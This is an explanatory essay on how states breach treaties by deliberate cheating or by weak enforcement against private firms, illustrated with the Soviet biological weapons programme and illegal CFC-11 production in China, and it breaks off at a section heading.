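# Deliberate state cheating and weak enforcement against private actors in treaty breaches

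## What a treaty breach is, and who can commit one

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law, and a state breaches it by failing to meet its requirements. A government can do this deliberately, as the Soviet Union did when it kept building biological weapons in secret after joining the 1972 convention that bans them. Private firms can also do what a treaty prohibits. Decades later, small factories in China made CFC-11, a chemical that destroys the ozone layer, although the ozone treaty had phased it out and Chinese law prohibited making it. Other states then had to judge how hard the Chinese government had tried to stop them.

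Both deliberate cheating and weak enforcement against private actors can put a state in breach. The standard explanation comes from the International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that the United Nations set up to put the rules of international law in writing. Under Article 2 of its articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes acts, such as a ministry running a weapons laboratory, and omissions, such as an inspectorate never visiting a factory. The failure to visit is a breach if the treaty obliges the state to inspect. A government cannot defend itself by citing its own statutes, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is wrongful.

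The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and two decades later governments were still debating whether to turn them into a treaty. But according to the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*, lawyers have generally accepted them as a reliable restatement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through settled practice.

### Ordered, tolerated and unpoliced breaches

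Breaches differ in the central government's role. In an ordered breach, the central government commands the forbidden conduct or carries it out. In a tolerated breach, private persons or local authorities carry it out, and the central government knows and could stop them but chooses not to. In an unpoliced breach, the central government forbids the private or local conduct, or means to prevent it, but fails to detect or stop it. These categories describe what a government knew and wanted. They are not legal categories, and most of the legal rules depend instead on who acted and what the state had promised.

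A finer scale exists for cyber attacks, which constantly raise the same problem when hackers strike from a country's territory and its government denies any part in it. In *Beyond Attribution*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey (2012) complained that analysts had become fixated on tracing the attacking machines. Such tracing rarely succeeds because the internet offers more anonymity than security. Healey argued that policymakers often have more use for knowing which government is to blame. The brief therefore proposed holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens, and graded that responsibility in ten steps. The scale applies fairly well to treaties if "breach" replaces "attack".

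| Healey's step | What the government does | Kind of breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it | Unpoliced |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but is unable to stop it | Unpoliced |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows of the attack and takes no official action | Tolerated |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy | Tolerated |
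| 5. State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support | Tolerated |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates private attackers, for instance by suggesting details | Tolerated, close to ordered |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act on its behalf | Ordered |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own units, which attack | Unpoliced, if the leadership means to prevent it |
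| 9. State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Ordered |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private proxies together | Ordered |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Tolerated" is a mild word for steps 4 and 5, where the government encourages or helps the private party, but the private party still decides what to do. Step 6 is the closest call, because a suggestion from a security service may in effect be an order. Step 8 fits badly because the people who act are neither private nor local, yet the leadership did not want what they did. If the leadership finds out and lets them continue, the breach becomes tolerated.

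The right threshold on the scale depends on the purpose. *Cyber Red Flags*, interface's analysis of irresponsible state behaviour online, counts an operation as "state-backed" from step 4 upwards, which excludes cases where a government merely ignores its hackers. That is sensible for a study of how states use proxies, but it would leave out a lot for treaties, since a government that knows of a banned factory and leaves it alone may gain as much from the output as one that encouraged the owner.

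### Whose conduct counts as the state's

In law, attribution is the set of rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's. Specialists in cyber attacks also use the word for tracing an attack to its source and for publicly naming a culprit. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, distinguishes these technical and political senses from the legal one in its study of Russia's hacker proxies. A government can accuse another in a press release without showing that the legal rules are met.

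International law does not hold a state responsible for everything its nationals and companies do, though in theory it could. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that responsibility should cover only conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and that the law should recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Private conduct is therefore attributed to a state only if it has one of the links to the state listed in the 2001 articles.

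Article 4 covers the organs of the state, whether they legislate, govern or judge, and whether they belong to the central government or to a territorial unit. A province or a city police force therefore counts as the state. If a provincial bureau licenses a banned factory against orders from the capital, the licence is the state's own act, even if the central government did its best to prevent it. The factory owner's conduct would have remained private if the owner had gone ahead without a licence.

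Under Article 5, the conduct of a body that is not a state organ also counts as the state's if the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. For example, a private company that runs a prison acts for the state when it detains and disciplines inmates, but not when it buys office furniture.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials and empowered bodies even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. The International Law Commission points to the equivalent rule for armies in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its forces, including those that contravene orders. Healey's rogue unit falls under this article. The leadership's innocence may matter a great deal to diplomats, but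 the unit's act is still legally the state's.

The hardest cases concern private persons who work with a government without belonging to it. Article 8 makes their conduct the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. The central issue in *Nicaragua v. United States* was how much control this requires. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, and argued that American control over the contras made all their conduct American. In 1986 the Court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but it rejected the broader claim. It found that money, weapons and the contras' general dependence on the United States were not enough to make their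 abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed those abuses.

Not every court has accepted this demanding test. In the case of Duško Tadić, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia saw no reason why the threshold should always be high. It required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state goes beyond financing and equipping the group and helps plan and supervise its military operations. The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the two rulings. The tribunal was trying individuals and needed to know whether the war was international, which is a different question from whether a state is responsible. The International Court of Justice kept to effective control in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. According to Chatham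 House, however, lawyers generally consider overall control sufficient where the laws of war are concerned.

Under the effective control test, a state that subsidises a chemical company is not responsible under an arms control or environmental treaty for everything the company makes just because of the subsidy. The accuser needs evidence that officials ordered or directed the banned production. Such evidence seldom becomes public. In hacking cases, where contracts are secret and there are many intermediaries, Chatham House concludes that the high thresholds make attribution difficult in practice, and it counts this difficulty among the attractions of using proxies.

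Article 11, the last on the list, attributes to a state conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own after the event. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militant students in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as an act of Iran. The continuing occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to prolong it, though approval alone would not have been enough.

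State-owned companies, which matter greatly for trade in weapons and technology, have no article of their own. By default, such a company is legally separate from its owner. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a paper from the trade association of export credit insurers, requires a high degree of integration into the state's organisational structure before a company is treated as an organ of the state. Ownership or control of the shares is not enough. A company's conduct can also be attributed to the state in two other ways. If the company holds public powers, such as the power to issue export permits, Article 5 covers their use. If the government uses its position as owner to bring about a particular transaction, the company acts under the state's direction within the meaning of Article 8. A missile sale by a government-owned company is therefore not automatically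 a sale by the government.

These rules work well when a government orders a breach but badly when it tolerates one, because a government that knows what a private firm is doing and does nothing has neither instructed the firm nor adopted its conduct.

### Due diligence, effort and results

Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm by private actors under its jurisdiction. This makes it much harder for a government to benefit from private breaches while avoiding the involvement that would make them legally attributable to the state.

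The idea goes back at least to the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for a political crime of this kind only if it "has neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. Any neglect of these duties would have been Greece's own act, but the murders were not.

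In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That comes close to prohibiting tolerated breaches. In the Tehran judgment, the court similarly found that Iran was already in breach in the first days of the embassy crisis, when the students' conduct was still private, because it had done nothing to protect the embassy.

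Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a state has a duty to look for violations. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice said that a state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. The rules must cover private as well as public operators, and the state must monitor compliance effectively, so passing a ban without enforcing it is not enough.

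The care a state must take increases with its means and with the probability and gravity of the harm. A country with a developed economy and a capable administration must do more than a poor one. The Court accepted that when a state lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a lack of diligence. It added that scarce means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and that the standard rises as a country develops. The same lapse may therefore be a breach for one state and excusable for another. This makes due diligence fair but hard to apply from outside, because an accuser has to show what the other government could have done as well as what happened.

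Whether a state's effort matters depends on how the treaty frames the duty. A state breaches an obligation of result whenever it misses the required outcome, however hard it tried. It breaches an obligation of conduct only when it fails to make the required effort. The climate opinion takes an example of each from a single paragraph of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Every party has an obligation of result to prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions, known as a nationally determined contribution. A state that fails to submit a plan is in breach, and a plan prepared only as a formality does not satisfy the duty either. Every party also has an obligation of conduct to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving its plan. A state does not guarantee that it will hit its own target, but it must make best efforts to do so, including with regard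 to private emitters.

Whether a private act puts a state in breach often depends on whether the treaty requires a result or only requires the state to take measures. Suppose that a treaty requires each party to keep its national output of some chemical at zero, and an illegal workshop makes ten tonnes. If the duty is one of result, the state has breached it, even if the police raided the workshop within a week. If the duty is to take measures against production, the prompt raid may be enough to comply. Drafters who want states to answer for their private sectors without long arguments about effort will prefer a duty of result, while governments that doubt their ability to control private actors will hold out for a duty to take measures.

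The Court warned against overstating the distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result. Some obligations have features of both, the two types often coexist in one treaty, and neither is inherently more onerous. A demanding duty of conduct, such as the "stringent" diligence the judges required on climate, may be more burdensome than a duty to file a document every five years.

### The climate opinion and private emitters

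The same proceedings raised the question of private conduct. Companies and households produce most greenhouse gases, and some states argued that private emissions are not attributable to governments. They also argued that emitting is not itself wrongful, and that responsibility could not be assigned to any one country when so many contribute. Other states replied that the relevant conduct was the governments' own, namely their laws and policies promoting fossil fuels and their failure to regulate.

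The Court sided with the second group in paragraphs 427 and 428 of the opinion. The wrongful act is the breach of the state's obligation to protect the climate, not the emission of greenhouse gases as such. A state may commit this breach by producing fossil fuels itself, by granting exploration licences or subsidies, or by failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. In that last case, the state is responsible for its own failure of diligence, and the question of attributing the private conduct to it "does not arise".

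The judges held that even when many states contribute, science can determine each state's total contribution, and an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoer separately. A court can find a breach without proof of damage, but an injured state that claims reparation must show damage and a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and that damage. Because the duties protect a common interest, uninjured states may also demand that a breach stop, although they cannot claim reparation for themselves.

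For treaties that depend on private compliance, this reasoning avoids the effective control test. An accuser does not have to prove that a ministry gave a factory its orders, only that the treaty or customary law required the state to regulate and that the state did not do so with due care. A lack of due care can still be hard to prove, and a government that legislated, inspected and prosecuted in good faith will have a defence even if the private conduct continued.

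The opinion has limits as a precedent. It is not legally binding, though all 15 judges adopted it (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*), and it concerns an area where the duty to regulate private actors was already well established. Some readers thought it offered too little on business. Van Asselt, in *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, called it rather restrained on the private sector at first sight, but suggested that it still has important implications for companies. Foster, in a 2025 comment for the University of Auckland, saw this restraint as a possible strength because it keeps attention on governments, which have most of the obligations in international law.

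### Defection by choice and defection by weakness

Political scientists also distinguish cheating from failing to deliver. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a game played at two tables. At one, a leader negotiates with foreign counterparts. At the other, the leader needs the consent of domestic groups such as legislators, agencies, industries and unions. An agreement holds only if it succeeds at both tables.

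Defection can be voluntary or involuntary. Voluntary defection is familiar from game theory: a self-interested party reneges because nobody can enforce the contract. Defection is involuntary when a party cannot keep a promise because "ratification" has failed at home. Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse or implement an agreement, formal or not. If a debtor country's unions refuse to go along with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed in this sense, however the parliament voted. Factories that ignore a production ban can be seen in the same way.

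Putnam argues that involuntary defection can be just as fatal to cooperation as voluntary defection, and he takes his examples from economic diplomacy. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, US negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs valuation rule, but Congress never ratified the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise on textiles to President Nixon. Fear of such failures can also hinder cooperation. In the mid-1980s, doubts in Germany about whether the Reagan administration could carry out any promise to cut the budget deficit were a key obstacle to economic coordination, however good the president's intentions.

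An ordered breach is plainly voluntary defection, and an unpoliced breach is usually involuntary. A tolerated breach is harder to classify. The government chooses not to stop conduct that it could stop, but the conduct is someone else's, and the reason for tolerating it is often domestic politics. Closing the factories would put people out of work, or anger a province whose support the leadership needs. It then becomes hard to distinguish a government that can't comply from one that won't accept the political damage of complying. A government that would accept minor damage but not major damage falls somewhere between the rational cheat of the prisoner's dilemma and a helpless agent.

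Governments also have reasons to obscure whether a breach is deliberate. Putnam warned that a strategic negotiator might present a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, and that outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart. Weakness at home can also help in negotiations, because a leader who can credibly claim that parliament or industry would never accept more can concede less. Reputation sets some limit, since few governments will accept a new promise from one that keeps saying it is unable to comply. Putnam left open how far a country's reputation affects that of its negotiators, and vice versa.

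A government also partly chooses its capacity to enforce a treaty. If it wants a banned industry to survive, it can leave the inspectorate short of staff, without making a decision about any particular factory. After a few years, it can truthfully say that it did not know about the violations.

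## The Soviet biological weapons programme: cheating ordered from the top

The Soviet political leadership approved the biological weapons programme, and the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces, directed it. This makes it one of the clearest cases of a treaty breach ordered by a state, and weak enforcement played no part in it.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Article I bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons. Article II requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. A party may keep anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but not in types or quantities that no peaceful or protective purpose would justify. The same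 fermenter can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

The Convention has no inspection system. Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text, Leitenberg (2014) told the US House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Under Article VI, a party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Convention still had no verification mechanism in 2026, according to *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank.

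### The decision to cheat

Soviet work on biological weapons began in the late 1920s with microbes found in nature. By the late 1960s it had stagnated, and some officers saw no need for it now that they had nuclear weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) credits two men with reviving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science lagged badly. He argued that the Americans were likely to use it for weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was its main advocate in the General Staff. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Communist Party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Many of his former colleagues agreed that it was he who won the leadership over.

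A scientist made the proposal, but only the leadership could turn it into a programme. Zilinskas dates the leadership's decision to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg to the very end of 1971, when the party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion. On either date, the Soviet Union had decided to do what the Convention forbids before signing it, and was in breach from the day the treaty entered into force. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation intended to do much of the research. According to a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, who praised the programme as "biosecurity", the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued three further joint decrees, in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

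Brezhnev's role is less certain. The founding documents are still classified, and the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) never had the clearance to see them. Zilinskas infers that Brezhnev, who disliked military questions and left most of them to the Ministry of Defence, let it be known that he favoured the new biology, and that officials then acted on this without asking questions.

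Some of the people involved may have thought that they were only matching the United States. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists in compulsory briefings that it was continuing. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army also used a double agent to feed Moscow false messages about a covert American programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. However, a false belief that the United States was producing anthrax may have led the Soviet Union to expand its own production, according to the 2012 history as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). A treaty with inspections might have corrected that belief, though the belief would not have excused the breach.

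### Biopreparat and its military masters

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. These sites belonged to the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health and to Biopreparat. Staff figures are less complete, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

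The General Staff's 15th Directorate, which replaced an older directorate when the new programme began, provided military direction. The Military-Industrial Commission, under the Council of Ministers, helped keep the programme going. Secrecy was tighter than for nuclear weapons because, as Zilinskas points out, nuclear weapons were legal. Access to the programme required a special "F clearance", which very few people held in the first years. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the top decisions were made or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. They picked up what they knew from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments.

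Biopreparat was nominally civilian, but it acted on the state's instructions, so its conduct was still attributable to the Soviet state. The civilian label did hinder foreign intelligence services, because much of what an outsider might have noticed had an innocent explanation. Vaccine plants and microbiology institutes exist in every industrial country, and in 1974 the Soviet government issued a separate edict to promote biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

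Other parts of the programme made no commercial sense. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war with the United States, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. No firm would pay to maintain that capacity, since its only possible customer was an army. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their means of delivery, including spray systems for medium bombers and bomblets for air-dropped munitions. A company acting alone might conceivably have produced anthrax, but it would not have had the bombers to deliver it. These delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the intended targets were Europe, NATO forces there and China.

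### The Sverdlovsk deaths

An accident gave the outside world its first good look at the programme. In the spring of 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, releasing anthrax spores that the wind carried over part of the city and six villages beyond it.

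Nobody knows exactly how many people died, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths, and the witnesses' figure as about 105 deaths. One article put the toll as high as a thousand. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a system for detecting bioterrorism, gives 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax and 68 deaths in 43 days. The release may have contained only a few milligrams of spores.

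Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, which they said had given people anthrax of the gut. But natural anthrax nearly always infects the skin, and the gut form is rare. During an epidemic in Rhodesia, people ate a great deal of contaminated meat. According to *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic*, about 95 per cent of the cases that doctors saw there were uncomplicated skin infections, while Sverdlovsk had a vastly higher share of lung infections. People get anthrax in the lungs by breathing in spores, so the pattern suggested that the spores had spread through the air. Soviet and international scientists later traced the outbreak to the military facility.

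The leak alone would not prove that the state ordered the breach, since a careless private vaccine maker could also have run its plant without a filter. But a private company could not have sent the security service to remove hospital records, or had a government repeat a false medical explanation to the world. Both actions required several state bodies to cooperate.

But states also conceal accidents at lawful laboratories, or at least say little about them. In the autumn of 2026 a worker at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of what Russian officials called severe pneumonia of unknown origin. *Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reported that officials denied that it was plague or that the institute had had a biosecurity incident, but did not explain why some 200 of her contacts had reportedly gone into quarantine or under observation. Russian media reported that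 security services had escorted the ambulances. None of this is evidence of weapons work. The secrecy at Sverdlovsk means more because the spores came from a military compound that, according to Zilinskas, mainly existed to mass-produce pathogens for weapons.

### The defectors, and what Gorbachev knew

The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaching the Convention in a report to Congress in January 1984, according to the State Department (2025). It still had little idea of the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates his defection to March and Leitenberg to late October. Pasechnik disclosed that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Two of the world's best-funded intelligence communities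 had missed most of a programme with dozens of sites for well over a decade. Western governments learned of many of the signs of state direction only because insiders talked.

In March 1990 the United States and Britain jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and other senior figures raised it on as many as fifteen occasions. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

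Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg considers this certain from Politburo documents, in which the leadership discussed the programme from November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems". The proposal then was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, and the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. It is harder to establish how accurate Gorbachev's information was, because military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo. It is also unclear how much he could have done. By 1990 he was dealing with German reunification, food shortages and independence movements, and he had come to rely on hardliners for support. Leitenberg and Zilinskas credit him with trying to end the programme, but the British and American governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

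These doubts affect how much blame Gorbachev deserves, but they hardly change the kind of breach it was. He did not start the programme, but he knew of it, led the state that ran it and lied about it to other heads of government.

### Yeltsin's order and the closed laboratories

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States pressed President Boris Yeltsin into publicly admitting in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officers who had run it. Ken Alibek defected the same year and supplied further details.

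Zilinskas records that Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop. It is doubtful that the armed forces obeyed. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin apparently thought a decree would be enough, and he kept on the officers who had advised him in January 1992 to continue the work. After more defections, the American and British governments stated that the programme was still running in September 1992. They then got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to give access to the Ministry of Defence's biological facilities.

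That access was the closest substitute for the inspections that the Convention lacked, and it depended entirely on Russian cooperation. Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Western governments had more success when they paid to convert Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture sites to civilian work. This American and European aid brought foreigners into the sites and gave some assurance that the work there had become legitimate. Outsiders could thus check the civilian front that had once helped to hide the programme, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

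If Yeltsin sincerely ordered the programme to stop and the generals continued it anyway, their conduct would resemble that of the rogue units on Healey's scale, and Russia would still be responsible for its armed forces. But Washington repeatedly warned Yeltsin that something was wrong, and he left the same people in charge, so he was at best tolerating what they did.

American findings have since become more definite. In 2012 the State Department called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, a commentary from a conservative think tank. By April 2021 the department had concluded that Russia maintains an offensive programme, according to NDU Press (2023). It repeated the finding in its April 2025 report and added that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet effort. The department defines a state programme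 as one that the leadership has approved, so it is accusing Russia's leadership of approving the breach. It was more cautious about Iran in the same report, saying it did not know whether the leadership had given any directive to keep a weapons option open.

The department's verdict against Russia is more certain than the public evidence justifies. The department cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, Russia's failure to declare any of its military sites in the annual data exchange, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. All of this fits an offensive programme, but it might also fit a secretive defensive one. The department may have stronger classified evidence. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies linked to chemical and biological weapons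 and on four companies that supported them.

Russia denies having biological weapons or doing any illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Convention provides no inspectors who could check Russia's denial or its accusation.

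## Banned CFC-11 in China: small firms break the ozone treaty

The firms that broke the ozone treaty in China wanted cheaper foam, and no evidence has emerged that anyone in government told them to break it. Outsiders learned of the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the air, which any country can do because the gas escapes and spreads around the globe. The scale of the Soviet programme, by contrast, stayed hidden until its scientists defected.

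CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, was once a common refrigerant and blowing agent, the gas that makes polyurethane foam expand. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. It also warms the climate about 5,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out such chemicals and gives developing countries more time. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives the end date for CFCs as 1995 in industrialised countries and 2010 in developing ones, including China, which joined in 1991. Rich countries help pay for the switch through a Multilateral Fund, which had approved $623 million for China by 2005, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Because the Protocol limits what a country produces,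 the country's duty is an obligation of result.

China's environment ministry enforces the phase-out with quotas and licences. It caps the country's total capacity to make each controlled chemical and divides the permitted output among companies that apply for a share. A firm needs a licence to produce, import or export these chemicals, and must register with the authorities if it sells, uses or recycles them. Local agencies carry out regular inspections and spot checks. The ministry has gradually consolidated legal production into about 50 companies, which it watches closely.

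### How scientists detected the emissions

After 2010 the only CFC-11 still reaching the air should have come from the "bank", the stock left in old foam and cooling equipment. The bank held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. It leaks less as it empties, so scientists expected the concentration in the atmosphere to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed instead, from a steady 0.85 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012 to about 0.4 per cent between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*In Depth*, 2019) that nothing in nearly 30 years of research had surprised him more.

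The slowdown could have meant that more gas was entering the atmosphere or that the stratosphere was destroying less of it. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a source in the north, because air mixes slowly across the equator. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels in autumn air samples tended after 2012 to rise and fall with those of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Those two gases had risen and fallen together since at least 2009, but CFC-11 had not followed them before. Wind calculations traced the polluted samples to eastern Asia.

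To convert concentrations into tonnes, the team used a simple model that divides the atmosphere into a few large boxes and tracks what enters, leaves and moves between them. It gave emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. In more detailed models that allowed for unusual winds in the stratosphere, the rise might have been as little as half that. But when the team held emissions constant, these models did not reproduce the observed widening of the gap in concentrations between the hemispheres.

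Montzka and colleagues then considered sources that would not breach the treaty. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from insulation, but this should happen first in the developed countries that used most of the chemical in the 1970s, and American emissions had declined. Faster leakage from existing products could explain the figures only if the leakage rate had doubled in 15 years. Some CFC-11 forms by accident when factories make other chemicals, but the amounts should be small, and factories can capture them. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

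### Tracing the gas to Shandong and Hebei

A year later a team led by Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, located the source of about half of the increase. *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, published by Dialogue Earth, describes the team's method. Most monitoring stations, chiefly in North America and Europe, showed the expected decline in emissions from the regions around them. But at two stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and another on the Japanese island of Hateruma, the CFC-11 concentration spiked whenever polluted air arrived from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes had grown since 2013.

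The team traced the spikes to their origin by inverse modelling. A computer model can use weather data to calculate how much of the gas released at any point will reach a given station. Inverse modelling works backwards from the measurements to the map of emissions that best reproduces them. If a station records high values when the wind has crossed Shandong and low values when it has come from the open sea, the best map will show emissions in Shandong. According to Caixin, the team used four such models, and all four showed the largest increases in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a margin of error of 3,000 tonnes. That increase was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

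The method can identify a region but not a factory, because gas from neighbouring plants mixes before a plume reaches Korea, and many different arrangements of factories would produce the same readings at two stations. The researchers told Caixin that they could hardly locate sources more precisely than by province. Emissions also don't show exactly where CFC-11 is produced, since the gas escapes where workers blow foam as well as where it is made. The result also depended on luck. The researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

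Chinese experts disputed the figure. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration said there were too few stations and the estimate could be wrong by nearly 50 per cent, which is only slightly more than the margin the team itself had stated. Later evidence from inside China further weakens this objection. *Constraining emission estimates of CFC-11 in eastern China based on local observations* estimated total emissions of about 14,700 tonnes a year for 2014 and 2017–2018, using measurements from Mount Tai in Shandong and other local sites. That may be an upper limit, but it is close to the 15,000 tonnes derived from the stations abroad.

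Hu Jianxin of Peking University, who advises Chinese policymakers, had a better argument. If a tenth of the CFC-11 in foam escapes during manufacture, 7,000 tonnes of emissions imply 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's production quota for the main legal substitute. Hu asked who could be using so much. But the 70,000-tonne figure depends on the leakage rate. Industry estimates put losses during foam blowing at 17 to 50 per cent, so actual use may have been far smaller and could have fitted into the Chinese market.

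### The undercover investigation

While the scientists were narrowing down the region, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the firms by contacting 25 Chinese makers of foam and foam ingredients through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. These firms were in ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded from conversations with their executives that the practice was common across the industry. EIA estimated that China had emitted between 10,000 and 12,000 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017, enough to explain most of the global rise.

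That estimate extrapolates from a small, non-random sample to an industry of many firms. A salesman hoping for an order may also exaggerate. But EIA later had a laboratory test foam from three of the companies, and all the samples contained CFC-11.

New York Times reporters found much the same in Xingfu, a town in Shandong with some 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment (*In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, June 2018). A refrigerator factory owner told them that he and others had chosen the cheaper foaming agent to survive, and that nobody had come to check. During the interview, four officials came in, handed him a leaflet about environmental violations and closed the factory.

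### Why foam makers returned to a banned chemical

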